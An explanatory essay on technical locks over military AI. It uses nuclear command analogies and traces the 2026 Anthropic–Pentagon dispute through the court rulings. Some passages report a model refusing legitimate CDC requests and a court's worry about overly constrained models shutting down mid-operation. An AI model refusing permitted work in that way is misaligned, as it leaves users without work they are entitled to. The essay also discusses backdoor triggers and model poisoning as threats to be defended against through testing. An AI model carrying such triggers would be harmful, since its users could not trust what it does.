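# Should Outside Parties Hold Technical Controls over Military AI?

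## What a technical control is and who might hold one

Armed forces now use general-purpose AI models built by private companies. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's large language model, Claude, since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to accounts collected in *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), US Central Command relied on Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran in March 2026.

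A software supplier can keep some control over its product after the sale in ways that a supplier of artillery shells cannot. This has revived a question familiar from nuclear weapons, which is whether anyone outside the chain of command (the line of authority from the head of government down to the unit) should hold a technical means of stopping or limiting what the military uses. The answer depends a good deal on the kind of technical means.

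### Contract, refusal, lock

A supplier might, for example, want to rule out using its model to choose and attack targets without a person approving each shot. The supplier can ban this use in the contract or train the model to decline such requests. Alternatively, somebody can fit a lock that stops the model from running in that role until a person enters the right code.

Anthropic's usage policy (the contract terms on what a customer may do with a model) prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, the two limits at the centre of its dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and could not see directly what the Pentagon did with the model. When a customer breaks a term like that, the supplier can object, sue or stop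 supplying, but only after the breach and only if it finds out.

A trained refusal acts at the moment of the request, so it can work even if nobody discovers the misuse. But nobody holds a code that can lift it when there is a good reason to, and a determined user may get round it by rewording the request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. It can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

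A technical control, or lock, is a mechanism that prevents a system from acting, or from acting in a particular way, until the control's holder permits it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a simple one for AI chips. A cryptographic key works as a temporary password and unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used that up, it shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another key. This lock works the same way whatever the chip is being used for, so it would stop a chip that was translating weather reports as readily as one that was picking targets. A lock that blocked only the targeting would also have to recognise that use, which is much harder to build than a check for a valid key.

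### Veto, command and custody

The lock-holder is whoever can grant or withhold the permission. The lock-holder has a veto, which means it can prevent a use but not order one. Command is broader than a veto. US doctrine, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, defines nuclear command as the President's "exercise of authority and direction" over nuclear operations.

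The American Thor missiles that Britain hosted from 1959 to 1963 were under a dual-key arrangement, in which two governments must each act before anyone can use the weapon. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government could stop a launch by doing nothing but, if the mechanism worked as designed, could not bring one about alone.

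Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), accused Anthropic in February 2026 of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Even a real veto would not have let the company direct an operation, but it would still have given the company power. A holder who can stop a system in the middle of a campaign can use that ability to bargain, and commanders may start to plan around what the holder will tolerate. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call the supplier's version of this "withdrawal leverage". Their paper makes a conceptual argument without experiments, but this point needs little more than common sense to support it.

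Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish the authority to use nuclear weapons, which is legal or political, from the ability to use them, which is physical. Nuclear practice has a separate code for each. An authentication code proves that the person giving the order is entitled to give it, while an enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead. The best-known device that uses an enabling code is the permissive action link (PAL), which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone inserts a prescribed code. An outside party that held a lock on military AI would control something like an enabling code but would have no authentication code.

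Custody, by contrast, means physically possessing and guarding the weapon. On the Thor bases, American officers had custody of the warheads while British crews ran the missiles. In 1960 the two sides decided to keep the warheads permanently fitted, and American custody began to look doubtful. The US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, was warned that the "only real control" left to the Americans was one of the firing keys. By the same reasoning, the British, who had the other key, could claim exclusive custody too. A key gives its holder less control when someone else has the object it locks, because they have time and tools to work on the lock.

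### Where the model runs

Custody of an AI model means holding its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so it matters a great deal how an armed force gets its AI.

One way to hold a technical control is to host the model, so that it stays on machines where the developer controls the surrounding software and the customer sends requests to it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a deal of this type for classified work. Under the deal, the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates a "safety stack" of filters and checks, and no copies go on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. This gives the developer something close to a lock, because a filter can block a request as it arrives. But OpenAI says that if the government broke the terms, it could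 terminate the contract, which is an ordinary contractual remedy.

The other way is to install a copy of the weights on the customer's own network. Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read the prompts. The military version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. There is therefore no kill switch, which would let an outsider disable a deployed system remotely. Many classified systems also sit on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, so a shutdown signal from the developer could not reach them.

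A model running in the cloud could be under either of the two arrangements. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that Claude ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions, and its developer still had no access to it there.

An air gap blocks a kill switch's signal, but it does not defeat every lock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that run only if they have recently received an authorisation. Each chip generates a one-time number, the chip's owner passes it to the authoriser, and the authoriser sends back a licence. A chip that gets no new licence stops, so even a hidden or shielded chip can be stopped without an "off" signal. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when its lock breaks or cannot reach the holder, and fail-open if it keeps running.

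### The always/never problem

The choice between those two is a version of what the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never problem: a nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use, and never work otherwise. Feaver's testimony to the US Senate, *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* (2017), explains why these two demands conflict. Authorizing lower commanders in advance to fire protects against an enemy who destroys the leadership first, but it raises the risk that a confused or disobedient officer fires without an order. PALs reduce that risk, but make it harder to fire if the leadership is destroyed.

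An early Air Force plan illustrates the trade-off. The European Leadership Network (2025) traces the term "fail safe" to this plan, under which bombers would take off on alert but would not continue to their targets unless specifically instructed to. The bombers would therefore return home after a false alarm, but they would also return home in a real war if the enemy had disabled the transmitters needed to send the order. Feaver says that in the second case the system would "fail impotent", and he warns that an adversary who expects this has a reason to strike first.

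Suppose a headquarters uses an AI model to tell incoming missiles from decoys, and the chips it runs on lock unless a body outside the armed forces authorises them each day. An enemy attack cuts the link to that body. If the lock fails closed, the headquarters loses its model during the attack, and the enemy learns that cutting links is worthwhile. If it fails open, the model keeps working, but anyone can defeat the lock by unplugging the cable. Wei and Shu observe that failing closed may be safer but is still brittle unless the force has another model to fall back on.

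The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. A warhead sits unused for almost its whole life, so its lock does not interfere with daily work. A language model that summarises intelligence works all day, and its users would soon notice a lock that wrongly interrupted one request in a thousand. The Department of Defense's "never" standard is that the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must stay below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. It is hard to say what the equivalent figure would be for a model whose failures range from a poor summary to a strike on the wrong building.

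The right balance can also depend on the task. Brendan Rittenhouse Green, in War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, points out that a strategy of fighting with nuclear weapons depends on speed, while one of punishing an attacker afterwards does not necessarily need a quick response. By the same logic, a lock on a model that helps plan next month's logistics does far less harm than a lock on a model used for missile defence.

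### Who could hold a lock, and against what

A superior in the same state can hold a technical control, as with the United States' own nuclear weapons, in which case no outside party is involved. Another public body could also hold one. Green describes, and opposes, proposals to require approval from the Supreme Court or a special congressional committee before a nuclear launch. An ally can hold a control, as on the Thor bases, and so can the developer, most easily when it hosts the model.

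A neutral third party could also hold the control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can run the model outside approved hardware until an oversight body grants a key. It also allows for an arrangement in which several parties must authorise release jointly.

When several parties share a control, giving each of them a veto makes permission less reliable. If each of three holders answers a request 99 times in 100 and all three must agree, permission can come through only about 97 times in 100, even when none of them objects. If any two suffice, the figure rises to about 99.97, but no single holder has a veto. Both figures assume that the holders' failures to answer are independent, which could easily be false in a war.

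Who should hold a lock depends on its purpose. An armed force needs sound engineering to guard against accidents, but it doesn't need an outsider. A Columbia University page on PALs distinguishes safety mechanisms, which prevent accidental detonation, from security systems, which must resist a determined adversary. Its list of adversaries for PALs includes terrorists with a stolen bomb, deranged officers, and allies with their own plans for jointly controlled weapons. For AI, the counterparts would be a thief who copies the weights and a unit that uses a model against orders. A superior above that unit can hold the lock in both cases.

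A technical control against unlawful orders from the top works only if the leadership cannot simply command or replace whoever holds it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains why AI makes such orders more worrying. Officials and soldiers can refuse or delay an unlawful order, but as AI takes over their work, there may be nobody left to do so.

The last purpose is to prevent uses the model is not fit for. Anthropic gave this as a reason for its limit on autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude could not yet do the job reliably. For this purpose, the holder needs knowledge of the model more than independence. The developer has much of that knowledge, but it could give its test results to an official inside the military. The case for an outside lock therefore rests mostly on the risk of unlawful orders. Unfit uses support it only where the armed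 forces cannot or will not judge fitness themselves.

### Three answers and three standards

The first answer is that no outsider should hold a lock. The Washington Examiner's *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch* argues that the state must keep for itself the authority to stop, freeze or roll back the AI it depends on. The second answer is that developers should set limits on military use and keep some means of enforcing them, because they know best what their models can safely do. The third answer is that another public authority, independent of both the company and the commanders, should hold the lock.

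Each answer has to meet three standards. Legitimacy concerns whether the holder has a rightful claim to decide and whom it answers to for a wrong decision. Reliability covers both halves of the always/never problem, and whether the lock can withstand tampering by the people who have custody of the system. Acceptance concerns whether armed forces would install the lock and leave it working.

The third standard is easy to underrate. Feaver told the senators that in nuclear command, rules matter more than hardware, and people matter more than rules. He described a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior levels restrict the units below them, even at the risk of keeping them from doing their jobs, the more reason those units have to find work-arounds. The senior levels may not know about these work-arounds or fully understand them.

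## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon decided that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a war, and it began removing the company's products from its systems. The lawsuits that followed put an internal memorandum and three months of emails on a public docket, so readers can compare what officials feared with what the company could do. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in an order of 27 August 2026, and the government did not contest most of them.

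### From first use to ultimatum

Claude reached American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Judge Lin recorded this in her first decision in the case, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work was looser than Anthropic's commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

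The Pentagon accepted both bans and kept buying from Anthropic. Its counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and then gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, before March 2026, the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company. An armed force can therefore accept a supplier's limits for more than a year and then decide that the same limits are unacceptable.

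The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans, arguing mainly that Claude was not safe for those uses. From 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering.

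On 9 January 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy by instructing his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract to buy AI services. Such a term bars the supplier from adding limits beyond those in the law. The law, largely as the department's own lawyers read it, would then have been the only limit on how the department used the services.

Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. By the company's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but added that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude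 without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and denied that Anthropic had ever objected to a particular operation. He had also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

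At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

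### Two designations under two laws

A supply chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and the government uses it to exclude the supplier from contracts. Hegseth made two, one under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the other under section 4713 of title 41. Congress first enacted section 3252 in 2010 because it worried about attacks through the global market in information technology. That section defines the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) stresses that the two sections are separate legal authorities. The company received the written determination under section 4713 on 19 March, ten days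 after it went to court.

Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The department thus planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling it an unacceptable threat. Anthropic pointed out this contradiction to the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

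The measures hurt Anthropic before any court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about working with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A supplier may gain some leverage from its usage policy, but a buyer as large as the Pentagon also has a great deal of leverage.

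### What the Pentagon feared and what Anthropic could do

The case for the section 3252 designation rests on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. He argued that Anthropic was trying to give itself "an operational veto" by insisting on terms stricter than the law. He also argued that the company had become hostile and had the technical means to act on its hostility.

His main worry was a shutdown. He wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology, or alter the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt that the military had crossed its red lines. The company would need some connection to the running model to do either, but the administrative record (the documents behind an agency's decision) contained no description of one. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, declared that no such connection existed, and that the company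 could not reach a model it had handed over or see how the Pentagon used it. The government offered no evidence against this, and Judge Lin treated the point as conceded.

Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. But a deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it as a software company patches a program. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the Pentagon has to approve it and install it in place of the old one.

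The claim about backdoors is harder to dismiss. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until a rare trigger appears in its input, then fail or give misleading answers. The developer would need no connection to the deployed model. The defence against this is testing. Before each new Claude model goes into use, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work.

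Such tests cover only a small part of the inputs a model might receive in use, so they could miss a well-hidden trigger. But the government introduced no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and it did not claim that its audit of the Anthropic technology already in use had found anything malicious. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

As the case went on, the government narrowed its argument to the risk from model updates. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only updates and did not mention a shutdown. The department later told Judge Lin that it worried Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments,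 and that real-time access was not its "true concern". On this argument, a developer that cannot access a customer's systems still has some control over the customer, because it trains the next version, which the customer will want.

This argument has some merit, because models improve so quickly that a military customer could not stay on an old copy for long without falling behind. But control through training is much weaker than a lock. The developer must build in any restriction before it knows which operations the model will serve, and once the Pentagon has installed the model, the developer has no ordinary way to apply or lift the restriction. The Pentagon can also decline the new version. Every developer that trains models for the military has this power, including those that accept the "any lawful use" term, so it cannot by itself explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

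The government argued that Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and in the press had shown that the department could not trust the company to keep its models sound. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke at the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A buyer may reasonably care about trust, since nobody can fully inspect a large model and customers have to rely to some extent on its developer. But the courts split on whether a loss of trust can justify a formal finding of risk.

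### The phone call and the questioned operation

In his memorandum, Michael also accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which is the accusation that comes closest to describing an outside lock. He explained what he meant in his declaration of 24 March, after Anthropic had sued. At a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025, he said, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the department would have to call the company in real time to get authorisation for an exception to one of its red lines.

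Judge Lin read this as an offer to permit exceptions to the usage policy, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond that policy. Both descriptions could be accurate. Nearly all military uses of Claude would have needed no call, and allowing exceptions would have made the two bans less strict. But within the banned areas, the company would have decided case by case, possibly during combat, whether the military could go ahead.

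Anthropic may have meant to be flexible when it offered to allow otherwise banned uses after a phone call, but the offer could have alarmed a military planner more than the flat ban did. For example, a warship's crew might want an AI model to choose targets without human approval because too many drones are approaching for people to handle. If the contract bans this outright, the navy knows in advance and can equip the ship with something else. If the contract allows it after a phone call, the navy may come to count on permission that arrives late or not at all.

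The arrangement would still have had no technical enforcement. A commander who skipped the call would have broken the contract, but the model would have run as before and Anthropic would not have known. Claude might have refused the task because of its training, but it would have done so whether or not anyone had called.

Michael's last complaint was that during active military operations Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the company's terms clearly permitted. He later traced this to an unnamed Anthropic executive's remark to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational-support software. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude could do the task, objected to it on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that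 the company did not object to the use.

One remark is weak evidence of a plan to sabotage anything, but it helps explain why officials were alarmed. They already suspected the supplier of wanting a veto, and then they heard that one of its executives was asking about an operation.

The Pentagon, then, fought a limit in a contract and a remote lock that it feared Anthropic held on Claude. Nobody has shown that Anthropic held such a lock, and by the summer the government had stopped arguing in Judge Lin's court that it did. The case therefore offers no evidence on how a working lock would perform in wartime. It is much better evidence on whether the military would accept one, since suspicion of a lock, combined with a public quarrel, was enough for the department to try to expel a supplier whose product it admired.

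### Judge Lin's ruling

On 9 March, Anthropic filed challenges in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes. Judge Lin heard the challenges to the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She provisionally blocked all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Judge Lin's central finding was that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising the government in public. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if the company had kept its refusal private. She rejected this because the limits had been in force throughout the relationship without causing concern, and the private negotiations had stayed respectful. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the disagreement became public. She also held that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment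 by giving Anthropic no notice of the case against it and no chance to answer. Given that chance, the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access.

She held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as sabotage and hacking, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Michael had argued in his memorandum that the restrictive terms themselves met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. If he were right, any developer whose usage policy was stricter than the law could be designated a supply chain risk, however harmless its technology.

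The department had also skipped steps that the law requires. It never explained to Congress which less intrusive measures it had considered. Its own regulations call for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

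Judge Lin doubted that officials believed their own warnings. She cited the threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's "very close" email, and the government's later talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a newer model that, according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun to deploy.

The government had a stronger argument about subcontractors. Claude reached the Pentagon largely through other companies' platforms, so a decision to stop buying from Anthropic directly might have left the model in place. Judge Lin answered that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. Her answer is enough to reject the designation as the department had justified it, but it does not settle whether the ordinary rules would have solved the problem.

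Anthropic did not win everything. Judge Lin rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also said repeatedly that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier. Her ruling therefore protects a developer from punishment for insisting on limits, but it does not require any armed force to accept them.

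### The appeals court's ruling and the dissent

The challenge to the section 4713 designation went to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, where three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes them as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI technology during an active conflict.

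When the same judges heard argument on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked the lawyers to forget about "the kill switch in real time". He suggested that the department would still worry because the model is unpredictable. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. For both judges, the concern did not depend on whether Anthropic could reach a deployed model. In early June the Pentagon reviewed the designation and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

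The court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. The majority found it reasonable to designate Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

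That danger exists even without a kill switch. If a model's training leads it to refuse a task at a critical moment, the user is left without the model just as surely as if the developer had cut it off. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were a milder case of this. So Anthropic's lack of remote access does not fully answer the majority's concern.

But the danger has little to do with the two contract terms. Refusals come from training, so if Anthropic had signed the "any lawful use" clause on 27 February, the model on the Pentagon's networks would have behaved the same way as before. Judge Lin noticed a similar gap in the government's case. If the government feared that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever its contract said, accepting the Pentagon's terms could not have saved the company from designation.

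Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the argument in May she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach.

The two rulings can coexist for now because they concern different statutes and because appeals from Judge Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, not the D.C. Circuit. They differ most on how much evidence the government needs. Judge Lin wanted some concrete reason to suspect covert sabotage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the department had ample support for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude.

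Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

Some outside commentators have also criticised the ruling. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when the law's history points to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The concern matters in practice to any developer considering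 limits on military use, because the majority treated Anthropic's refusal to drop such limits as a reasonable basis for exclusion.

The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Judge Lin has struck down the section 3252 designation, but the one under section 4713 stands unless the full court takes the case and reaches a different result.

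## The case that armed forces should accept no outside control

Whether the Pentagon was right to refuse outside control is a separate question from whether it could lawfully punish Anthropic. On 5 June 2026 President Trump made that refusal national policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Such outsiders also may not materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year.

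The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum words the rule more broadly, barring any entity, "commercial or otherwise", from having this power without prior approval. The difference matters because people who reject outside control may be making either of two claims. The strong claim is that armed forces should never accept a constraint held by anyone outside the chain of command, including an ally or another public body. The weaker claim rules out only private suppliers. The memorandum is closer to the weaker claim, since another federal agency holding a lock would be neither a company nor an adversary.

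Officials and sympathetic institutes have made the case in pieces. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Decisions on force belong to elected leaders and the commanders who answer to them.
2. An outside veto moves power without moving responsibility.
3. A lock can fail at the worst moment, or its holder can use it then, and an enemy can attack or pressure the holder.
4. Law and military policy already limit what armed forces may do with AI.
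5. A force that depends on a supplier's consent deters its enemies less.

### Who decides on force

In his post designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the future of the armed forces (reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Breaking Defense, *Hegseth labels Anthropic a supply chain ‘risk’*, 2026). Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, argued that the government, not individual firms, should have the final say, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

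The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, makes a more careful version of this case. It filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that no company can reasonably expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

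Thayer accepts that a company may decline to sell at all, and Anthropic's defenders can build on this. If a company may refuse every sale, it is hard to see why it may not sell for some uses and decline others. Such a company withholds one tool, and the government can buy another, so the company has not decided anything about force. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, made a similar point at the appeals court, where Bloomberg Government reported her saying that the government can just not buy the model if it does not meet the government's needs.

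The answer to this is that limits can become outdated. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the uses of AI on future battlefields keep changing, unlike those of a gun or a jet engine. A limit agreed in 2025 may therefore rule out something in 2028 that neither side imagined, and by then the force may have built its daily work around the model. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which is a long time in a war. This is a good argument against limits that the supplier can reinterpret or extend after the sale. It is weaker against a fixed limit that officials read and accepted before signing, as they did with Anthropic's two bans.

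### Power without responsibility

Suppose a company that holds a technical lock on a military AI system refuses permission for a strike, and the enemy unit that survives destroys a convoy. The commander has to explain the loss to superiors, the Secretary of War to Congress, and the President to voters. The company's executives would answer to their shareholders. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* states that operational control "can’t rest with a private permission structure". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official gave the Pentagon's view that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command.

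But people could change the rules on responsibility. A contract or a statute could make a lock-holder liable for a wrongful refusal.

Holding a company liable, though, would probably keep the lock from working as intended. If the developer had to pay a billion dollars for wrongly blocking an operation and nothing for wrongly allowing one, its lawyers would approve everything. If it had to pay for both kinds of mistake, it would need to judge military necessity, usually without the intelligence the commander has. Damages are also a poor substitute for a court-martial or an election when a mistake has killed people.

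Another objection is that commanders may exercise less responsibility in practice than the premise assumes. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A commander who approves targets at that pace is formally responsible for each one but may have little chance to check it. Still, an outside lock-holder with the same records would have made the same mistake. The case therefore supports better data and slower approval, but only weakly supports an outside veto.

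### Failure at the worst moment

Michael's favourite example is Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield that would sit partly in space. He told Pirate Wires that some of its weapons would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound. AI might have to tell the warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire, and there would be no time to ask a company for permission. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael put a similar case to Amodei in early December 2025 and was outraged by his answer.

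Giving an outside party technical control also gives the enemy another target. A hostile state that cannot break into a military network might instead hack the outside party, bribe one of its employees or threaten its business abroad. Thayer's statement adds that a supplier's power to withhold or alter its technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

Michael has also warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military, according to Fortune (2026). But poisoning, like a backdoor, happens in training and doesn't require a lock, so an armed force that refused every outside lock would still face the risk.

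Missile defence is also the easiest use to exempt. Michael himself says Anthropic was willing to exempt it and also offered an exception for a drone swarm. Anthropic's other ban, on mass surveillance of Americans, does not concern 90-second decisions.

Michael replied that exceptions don't work. The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance* quotes him as saying, "I can’t predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. A list of exceptions will always be somewhat out of date, and the military would have to negotiate every addition with the supplier. This is a real difficulty, but the Pentagon keeps lists of exceptions in its own rules and manages well enough, because it can amend them when it likes. The argument from urgency is close to decisive against a lock that someone must open during an engagement,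 but much weaker against a lock on slow work or one the holder opens months in advance.

### The limits that already exist

When the Pentagon asks for all lawful uses, it relies on the law to exclude the bad ones. The law of armed conflict binds commanders whatever weapon they use. The principle of distinction allows them to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law also prohibits causing suffering that serves no military purpose. An attack that an AI model helped to plan must meet the same tests as any other.

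Military lawyers also review weapons before the armed forces acquire them. They ask, for example, whether a crew can aim the weapon at a particular military target, since a weapon that can't be aimed this way is unlawful however carefully the crew behaves. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires legal reviews of autonomous weapons to cover domestic and international law. When a weapon needs senior approval, lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and another review before fielding.

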